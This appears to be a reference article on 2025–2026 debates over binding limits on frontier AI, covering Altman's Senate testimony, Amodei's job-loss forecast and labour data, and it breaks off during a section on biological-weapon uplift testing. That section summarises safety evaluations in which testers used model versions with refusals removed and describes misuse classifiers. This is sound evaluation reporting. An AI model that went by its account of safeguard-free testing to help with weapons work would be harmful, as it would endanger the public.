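# AI executives' calls for binding limits on frontier AI in 2025, and the political reaction

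## Background: frontier AI, kinds of limit, and the politics of early 2025

During 2025 the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems warned publicly that AI could put large numbers of people out of work, help someone make a biological weapon, fight wars with little human direction or escape human control. Some of them also asked governments for new laws. People used the phrase "calling for regulation" for both a duty to publish a document and a worldwide ban. Most of what executives asked for in 2025 was compulsory disclosure or tighter control of chip exports. Their demands that governments be able to stop a model, or that companies slow down together, came mainly in 2026.

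### Frontier models and company promises

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Few companies can train a frontier model. The best-known developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, along with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek.

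Money explains much of this. In a prepared statement printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule, if one gain in intelligence multiplies a company's bill by ten, the next gain of the same size will multiply it by ten again.

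That relation is also why lawmakers usually identify frontier models by training computation. There is no agreed measure of intelligence, but a developer can count operations, and a common legal threshold is 10^26 of them (a hundred million billion billion). Training computation is only a crude proxy for ability. Altman added in his statement that OpenAI had found how to raise a model's ability by using more computation when the model runs, which a training threshold doesn't count.

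Until 2025, frontier developers in the United States operated mostly under rules they had written themselves. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments on AI risk (Crowell & Moring, *The Future is Here*, 2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and reducing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own stated thresholds. No court can enforce these promises, and a company can reword them or let them lapse.

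Because OpenAI's commitments under Biden were not legal duties, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had to ask the company in writing in 2025 whether it still maintained them. OpenAI's reply, in the Senate Commerce Committee record, was neither a yes nor a no: it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use" of AI. The company did say plainly that it remained committed to the Seoul commitments.

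### Six kinds of limit

A binding limit is a rule with legal force that restricts or sets conditions on developing or releasing a model. The proposals of 2023 to 2026 fall into six kinds, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Disclosure: a developer must publish its safety plans, test results or incidents, but the government gets no power to stop a model. California's SB 53, law since September 2025, is an example.
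2. Mandatory testing: a developer must examine a model for dangerous abilities or let outsiders do so, as with a compulsory test for help with biological weapons.
3. Power to block release: a model needs official permission, as under the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023.
4. Control of chips: a government decides who may buy the processors that training requires, as the United States does with exports to China.
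5. Agreed slowdown: developers hold back together for a time, as in the six-month pause that an open letter sought in March 2023.
6. Prohibition: nobody may build a certain thing at all, as under a treaty against superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The list ranks limits by how much freedom a developer loses, but chip controls don't fit this ranking well. They don't restrict what an American developer may train or release, while for a Chinese developer they may be the harshest limit on the list. An executive can therefore favour very strict chip controls and oppose every other limit without contradicting himself. Someone who supports disclosure has also not agreed to licensing, though political opponents often argue as if disclosure led straight to it.

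### The precedents of 2023 and 2024

The first demand to draw wide attention was for a slowdown. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Musk, but no lab paused. Musk had founded xAI, a frontier developer, earlier that month, on 9 March, according to a background note in the Senate Commerce Committee record. Altman did not sign and complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

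Two months later, on 16 May 2023, Altman made his own proposal before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying he would first set up a regulator. Developers would need its permission for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and it could later withdraw that permission. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that the body could be American or global. Altman also wanted testing requirements before release, which DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* lists alongside labelling and more international coordination. On the scale above, his proposal is the third kind of limit and includes the second.

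GeekWire reported that Altman wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. OpenAI was already doing some of the work that a licence would have required. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that the company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, with outside experts probing it for faults. A licence would have made such testing compulsory and let someone outside the company decide whether the results were good enough.

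The law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a federal AI agency, but no such agency followed. On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It included no proposals for rules. Some commentators suspected public relations or regulatory capture, in which firms shape the regulation that covers them to serve their own interests.

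President Biden came closer to a binding rule in October 2023, when he issued an executive order requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The order did not require them to make this information public.

California's legislature went further with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance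 every year from 2026, but no agency would have licensed models.

OpenAI opposed the bill and Musk supported it. After Wiener amended it in August, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a rule based only on a model's size doesn't account for whether the model is used where it can do harm, and could give people false comfort about smaller models that are just as dangerous.

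### The change of climate in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan to keep America's lead in AI. The officials in charge included David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both appear throughout the disputes that followed, as do two Republican senators. Ted Cruz of Texas chairs the Commerce Committee. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who is much more suspicious of the industry, was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard testimony from Altman in 2023.

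Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's new position abroad at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He told the governments there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also advised suspicion when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, since the rules might benefit the incumbent. White House officials later made the same argument against Anthropic by name. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

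The same day, Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. He wrote that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and that the delegates had given too little time to security risks and economic disruption. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about safety plans, which companies had so far published voluntarily. Disclosure is the weakest limit on the list, but requiring it already ran against the US government's stated policy in February 2025.

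The companies' next chance to make policy requests was the White House's call for comments on the Action Plan, which were due in mid-March. The Hill reported that the submissions largely overlapped, with several companies and trade groups asking for a clearer federal framework and no measures that would slow innovation. In its 15-page submission, OpenAI proposed voluntary partnerships between companies and the federal government, along with relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, also wanted federal law to override state law, with voluntary, industry-led standards.

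Anthropic pressed for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and cited the first Trump administration's restrictions as a model that had worked. OpenAI's export proposals also centred on China. Both companies could request these restrictions without offending the new administration because the restrictions applied to others.

### Altman before the Senate, 8 May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before Cruz's committee, for a hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race". He appeared with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Cruz opened by saying the country faced a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe". He cited the 1990s internet as the model for light regulation, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported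 the Biden approach. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

Altman's prepared statement asked for chips, energy and data centres but did not propose regulating models. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during Trump's term. The term loosely means a system that handles complex problems at human level in many fields. In 2023 he had argued that the growing power of models justified a licence. He no longer proposed one, although he expected models to become far more powerful within four years.

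According to the Senate Commerce Committee transcript, Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman gave the reply that made the news: "I think that would be disastrous." Cruz had supplied both the adjective and the comparison with Europe, so a witness could reject that process without rejecting every kind of licence, but Altman did not draw the distinction. His reasons hardly touched on approval. He spoke of computing power, algorithms and data as the three inputs to AI, of rules on training data that might put American firms behind, and of the need to build infrastructure and make chips at home. He was "nervous about standards being set too early", though content for a government body to adopt them once industry had worked them out. Su and Smith agreed with him, and Smith also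 warned against preapproval by the states.

Two premises at the hearing were shaky. Large majorities in both chambers of California's legislature had passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, but Cruz, citing the bill as an example of the danger, called it "a California DMV for AI model registration" that had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The EU's AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models and, for the most powerful, to test them and report serious incidents, but it does not require a licence before release. Those duties began only in August 2025, so they can hardly explain the delayed European launches that Altman, speaking to another senator, attributed to "this long process before a model can go out".

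Schatz spoke next and tried to bring the discussion back to actual proposals. He said nobody, "even on this side of the dais", was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether Altman was saying that self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He favoured some policy but thought it could easily "go too far", and said he had grown more afraid of that "as I have learned more about how the world works". He named no policy that he would support. Instead he drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it themselves. The comparison was an odd one for his side of the argument, because a new type of airliner in the United States cannot carry passengers until a federal agency has certified it.

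In his other answers, Altman likewise supported safety work but was cool towards making it mandatory. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that regulation should depend on risk. When Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about independent evaluations "done voluntarily", Altman told him that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST, its standards institute, to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." OpenAI's later written answers praised its work with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, as a good model for "a voluntary partnership". All four witnesses welcomed Trump's plan to rescind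 a Biden rule that capped chip exports to many countries, but accepted that some restrictions should remain.

Reporters treated the testimony as a reversal. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted it with Altman's endorsement of licensing two years earlier, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, called it a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders. On licensing, that seems right. Altman never explicitly withdrew the 2023 proposal, and he still said there should be guardrails, but a senator from each party gave him an opening to defend some version of it, and he took neither. He explained that he had learned how easily regulation overreaches. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Both explanations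 could be true, and the transcript is not enough to choose between them. The senators had moved as well. Members of both parties had wanted an agency in 2023, but no senator at the 2025 hearing argued for licensing frontier models.

The witnesses did want Congress to protect them from state regulation. When Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Altman about a patchwork of state rules, he said it would be "quite bad". He could not see how a company would comply with 50 sets of regulation, and preferred a single, light federal framework. Cruz ended by asking all four witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation of AI, or some other form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one federal approach with a light touch "sounds great to me". Smith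 was more enthusiastic. He said federal leadership would help the industry grow, especially on product safety and "pre-release reviews", a reason that fit awkwardly with the rest of the morning's testimony. Within days, House Republicans had written a ten-year ban on state AI rules into their budget bill.

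## Mass unemployment: Dario Amodei's warning of May 2025

Twenty days after Altman told the Senate that he favored a single, light federal approach to regulation, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI might soon leave 10 to 20 percent of American workers unemployed. His warning was among the starkest from any AI executive in 2025, but the remedies he proposed would not have limited what developers could build. Senators of both parties were still quoting his figures that autumn.

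### The forecast and the remedies

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The American labour force then numbered about 170 million, with some 4.2% unemployed, so the range implies roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work.

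Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, and the interview includes no model or data to support either figure. His warning covers May 2026 to May 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute it. He also expected the losses to come during a boom. In one scenario he thought quite possible, the economy grows by 10% a year and the government balances its budget while a fifth of people have no work.

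On how to respond to job losses, Amodei told Axios that "the first step is warn". Anthropic had set up an Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use its model Claude, and he hoped other developers would share similar data. Axios also listed ideas from Anthropic and others: teaching workers to use AI as an aid, briefing members of Congress, retraining people and spreading the AI companies' wealth. Amodei expected "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies".

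None of this restricts the training or release of a model. Publishing usage data resembles disclosure, but Amodei hoped other companies would do it voluntarily. He also ruled out a halt, saying that nobody could step in front of the train and stop it, though people could still steer it.

### What a 3% tax would raise

The most concrete proposal was a "token tax". Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model. Perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earned each time someone used a model would go to the government for redistribution. Amodei acknowledged that the tax was against his financial interest but called it a reasonable solution.

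A developer that earned $10 billion a year from the use of its models would owe $300 million at 3%. That is $30 for each of 10 million newly unemployed people, the low end of Amodei's range. To give each of them $10,000 a year, the government would need $100 billion, and the industry would need annual taxable revenue of about $3.3 trillion, roughly a tenth of the American economy. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. At that level of revenue, it would take twenty years to raise $2 trillion.

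The tax also falls on the developer's revenue, while much of the gain from replacing workers may go to their employers. If a firm spends $6,000 a year on AI instead of $60,000 on a junior analyst, the 3% token tax raises $180, while the government loses about $9,200 in payroll taxes, as well as the analyst's income tax. It would recover some of this if the firm's taxable profit rose. The token tax would therefore have been a modest start on redistribution, and too small to discourage many employers from automating.

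### Why this time might be different

Amodei's argument has three parts. First, developers keep improving their models until these match people at more and more tasks, in many occupations at once. Second, companies stop using AI mainly to help their employees and give whole jobs to agents, AI systems that work with little supervision. Amodei thought this shift could take "as little as a couple of years or less". Third, the change happens quickly. Axios described employers seeing the savings at about the same time, and then they stop advertising jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff they have. Junior workers suffer first in this account, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss someone.

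In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that also called for mandatory testing of models, Amodei responded more fully to the objection that earlier technologies also destroyed jobs and employment recovered. He argued that AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier machine, and that it may change the economy faster. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software can usually move to other office work, but if AI takes over most office work at once, she has no similar job to move to.

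Amodei named two mechanisms that normally protect workers. One is the Jevons paradox, in which people may buy so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that the total work involved goes up. The other is comparative advantage, by which people can still earn a living even if a machine is better at everything, by doing the work where the machine's advantage over them is smallest. He didn't deny that these mechanisms exist, but thought AI might advance too fast for either to protect workers.

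Executives who disagreed mostly appealed to history. *Behind the Curtain* contrasted Amodei's fears with a September 2024 essay in which Altman wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. According to a newsletter reposted as *Saturday, May 31* (2025), the investor Mark Cuban replied to Amodei that earlier automation had displaced workers such as secretaries for a while but eventually created new industries and jobs. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use. In Paris that June, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang accepted that AI would change everyone's job, including his own, but expected more productive companies to hire more people.

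These replies are good evidence that economies adapt in the long run. They are weaker evidence about the next five years, the period Amodei was talking about, since lamplighters did not lose their work in a single business cycle. Cuban and Huang could fairly answer that Amodei had given no evidence that job losses would come that quickly.

Some economists challenged Amodei's timeline. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, which accompanied an October 2025 study from the Budget Lab at Yale, argued that computers and the internet took decades to transform workplaces because firms had to invest, reorganise and satisfy regulators. Similar obstacles remain in law, finance and medicine. The article noted that radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, even though AI can outperform doctors at reading some scans. One of its figures supports Amodei, however. About half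 of the conversations with the Claude chatbot helped people with their own work, but among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77% of the uses were automation.

### What the data show

The Yale study tracked the mix of occupations across the whole economy for 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs, those where AI could save time on the most tasks, should have fallen. It stayed steady. The researchers also did not find that a growing share of unemployed people came from these jobs. The occupational mix was changing slightly faster than in the early years of the computer or the internet, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT's release. By the researchers' own account, their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss smaller effects.

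Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) cited the Yale finding alongside a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. Through September 2025, employers had explicitly linked only 17,375 job cuts that year to AI. That count depends on what companies choose to announce and excludes jobs they decided not to fill.

Early signs of job losses from AI, if there are any, appear in payroll records. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen released *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of young workers that they have since updated (2026). It uses ADP payroll records for a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks the number of employees of each age month by month.

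The original version reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The update uses a simpler comparison. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of about 19% (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). On the same measure the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025, so it has widened by about 4 percentage points, rather than the 6 that comparing 13% with 19% would suggest.

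About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and most of the fall comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, so the figure doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists. These findings fit the early stage of Amodei's account rather well.

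Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless decline to say that AI caused the gap. Some of it predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it persists when technology firms are excluded and kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which weakens two popular alternative explanations. They also agree with the Yale researchers about the wider economy. Total employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

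Other work from 2026 is no more conclusive. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% early in the year, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, thought AI might be part of the reason. A Brookings review found the research too immature to establish harm to particular groups, partly because most studies compare trends across occupations ranked by likely exposure to AI, and those trends can differ for many other reasons. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported his argument and contrasted it with Amodei's warnings.

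By mid-2026, there was reasonable but disputed evidence that AI was making it harder for young people to get a first office job. Nobody had found that close to half of these jobs had been lost, and there was no sign of the economy-wide rise in unemployment that Amodei had said could begin as early as May 2026.

### Washington's answers

The White House did not endorse the forecast. Axios noted in May 2025 that Trump had been quiet about the risk to jobs, although his former strategist Steve Bannon predicted that it would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, stated that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it, but told the Labor Department to study the effects through a new research hub. In October, Sacks attacked Anthropic much more sharply, accusing it of spreading fear to win favourable rules, but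 his criticism was about regulation generally.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent and the senior minority member of the Senate's health and labour committee, went much further than Amodei. On 6 October 2025, his staff warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years.

The staff obtained this number by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a chatbot's underlying model, rate 15,638 task descriptions from a federal database covering 774 occupations. The model rated whether technology could automate each task within ten years: not at all, with a human involved, partially or fully. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number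 of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results for all occupations. For accountants, for example, they arrived at 64%, or about 992,000 jobs.

The prediction depends on how tasks are converted into jobs. If software can do 40% of a nurse's tasks, a hospital may employ fewer nurses, or the same number may see more patients. The calculation is based on the first outcome, which gives a loss of 1.3 million nursing jobs. It leaves out the cost of the technology, employers' willingness to adopt it and any new jobs. The Stanford economists used similar ratings, but only to sort occupations before checking how employment in them had changed.

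The 97 million figure does not test Amodei's claim either. It amounts to more than six in ten American jobs, and the largest losses on the list are among fast-food workers, whose replacement would need robots as well as language models. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff acknowledged "tremendous uncertainty" and wrote that no one knows exactly what will happen, but they put the figure of nearly 100 million jobs in their subtitle, where readers might see it without ever reaching that caveat.

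The report's proposals included a tax on automation, a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock. Like Amodei's token tax, these measures would redistribute the gains without stopping anyone from building a model. The report had no legal force, and Congress enacted none of the three. The CHRO Association observed that, at a committee hearing that month, Democrats stressed protecting workers and Republicans stressed innovation.

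Measuring AI's effect on jobs attracted support from both parties. On 5 November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). In Warner's press release (2025), Hawley said that experts projected unemployment of up to 10–20% within five years, the same range Amodei had given, but did not name him. The bill would require public companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end according to CIO Dive. The reports would also cover hiring, retraining and jobs left unfilled because of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), and the department would publish the results.

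Including unfilled jobs is important because the Stanford study found the change mainly in hiring, and a count of layoffs alone would largely miss it. Employers would still have to judge whether AI was the reason, and a company could blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Unlike the disclosure rules that Anthropic sought for model safety, the bill would apply to employers throughout the economy and would give the government no information about what a new model can do.

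The bill went to the health and labour committee and seems to have stalled there. Senator Mark Warner (2026), describing his work on AI and jobs the following April, said only that he had introduced it. In July one of the committee's panels held a hearing that favoured a rival bill from Hickenlooper and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes that bill as adding questions about AI to federal surveys and inviting companies to share data voluntarily. Employers would have to disclose whether AI had played a part in a mass layoff. Most of the experts at the hearing played down the danger of mass unemployment and worried more about how young people would gain experience.

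### Anthropic's plan of June 2026

Amodei's own message shifted in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported on 5 May that Amodei was "changing the narrative", and Fortune later described May as a softening and June as a return to the harder line. In his June essay, Amodei warned of job loss that might endure, which went further than the spike in unemployment he had spoken of in 2025. But he also softened the forecast, repeating neither the 10–20% range nor the deadline and writing only of "a decent possibility" of significant lasting losses. He insisted he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom".

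Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States. Brookings called it the first from a leading AI developer. It ties the government's response mainly to the unemployment rate:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that keep and retrain staff |
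| 2 | About 10% | Unemployment benefits that lengthen automatically; payments to people whose benefits have run out; rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; new taxes, perhaps on AI use; perhaps a basic income or a public fund with stakes in AI |

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Anthropic also wanted some measures regardless of the unemployment level, including better statistics and a requirement that AI developers and other firms report how they use AI and how it affects their workers. In 2025 Amodei had only hoped that other developers would share such data.

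The larger change is in the second tier, where Anthropic would support "government regulations and incentives at the firm level" to slow the displacement of workers if unemployment reached about 10%. Amodei's 2025 remedies had included nothing of this kind. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. They would restrain the rollout of AI in the economy but not the training of more capable models. They would also come late, when some 10 million more Americans might already be out of work.

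The revenue tax, by contrast, became a more distant prospect. Amodei had called it a reasonable solution in 2025, but the framework mentions levies on AI use only in the third tier, as one of several candidates that Anthropic was "not yet ready to advocate". A separate list of ideas, which Anthropic said were not necessarily its own positions, includes taxes on automation in the middle scenario. It is also unclear when the third tier would begin, because that depends on which past peak in unemployment counts. American unemployment hit 25% in 1933, as Gizmodo pointed out, and briefly passed 14% in 2020. If the 1933 peak counts, even the 20% worst case in Amodei's original forecast would not reach the third tier.

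Anthropic backed the proposals with $350 million, including $200 million for research into economic policies and $150 million for a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers. Trump, who had said little about jobs a year earlier, was now talking of "giving back something to the public", according to an Associated Press report carried by WBOC.

Senate Democrats then proposed measures similar to parts of the plan. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), proposed in September, would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that Ron Wyden of Oregon followed in October with a bill that would pay unemployment benefits for up to 52 weeks, twice as long as now, when joblessness rises sharply. Both bills, like the Warner-Hawley bill,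 will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

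## Biological weapons: developers' warnings and the demand for testing

When Anthropic and OpenAI warned in 2025 that their models might help someone make a biological weapon, they published test results, whereas Amodei published no data to support his forecast about jobs. Federal officials were more willing to act on the weapons warnings, but they placed new duties on laboratories and sellers of DNA, and none on AI developers.

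### What a model might add

Making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, and a mistake at one of them can ruin the attempt. Much of the relevant science is public, but it is scattered and contradictory. Scientists learn some of the necessary skills in the lab and rarely write them down.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that a capable model, unlike a website, might help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. The model could also sort reliable information from bad. With this help, a person with basic scientific training might get past steps that now need an expert. Anthropic was more worried about biological weapons than other weapons because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have already removed some of the material obstacles.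 It still called the danger low-probability and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its safety level 3 (ASL-3). It had released every earlier model under level 2. Anthropic requires level 3 for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

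The central evidence was a controlled trial. Anthropic hired outside participants and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In the model's system card, which summarises its tests and safeguards, Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for the control group and 63% for people using Opus 4. It called the ratio, 2.53, the model's "uplift". People using Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 42% on average, an uplift of 1.70.

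Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable, so Opus 4 passed, but narrowly. With the control group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's average, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. A different group of ten participants could easily have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

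The other threshold was less useful. Anthropic said that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, but in this trial even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also expressed this threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have reached it either, since the largest possible difference was 0.75.

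The remaining tests gave mixed results:

- In one of two long virology exercises that the model worked through by itself, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. It scored 0.72 in the other.
- It answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did. That was one fewer than its predecessor, and well short of the 27 that would have met Anthropic's threshold.
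- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk at some steps, along with critical errors that would have defeated many attackers.

Every participant in the trial also made critical errors, with or without Claude. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, nonetheless told TIME, in an article reposted on Longterm Wiki, that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "basically, our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic's formal position, in *Activating ASL3 protections*, was that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter level and was adopting it early as a precaution.

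Anthropic's new safeguards included classifiers to prevent misuse. These smaller programs check users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which would slow a thief down because a model's files are very large.

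### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as having "High" biological capability, according to Fortune (2025). The company defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

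OpenAI listed seven kinds of biological test, none of which compared people who had the agent with people who didn't. Most compared the model's answers with those of experts, and the results varied widely from test to test. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median scientist's 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave the agent ten very hard questions requiring a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

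Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts provided the closest thing to a measure of how much the agent would help people. Each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 and thought it would most benefit graduate students with laboratory experience. In their view, a beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced user by months. OpenAI did not observe any novices using the agent, so the conclusions about novices rest on expert opinion.

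OpenAI was cautious because its earlier models had already been on the cusp of the High threshold, and a series of improvements that each looked minor would eventually cross it. Like Anthropic, it acted because it couldn't show that the model was safe without extra protection, which is a much lower standard for acting than showing that the model was dangerous.

The decision also changed what outsiders would need to check. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI was for the first time arguing that a system was safe because of its safeguards, rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. Filters have to work once a model is capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, whereas a faulty filter on a weaker model does little harm.

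### From a written plan to a laboratory

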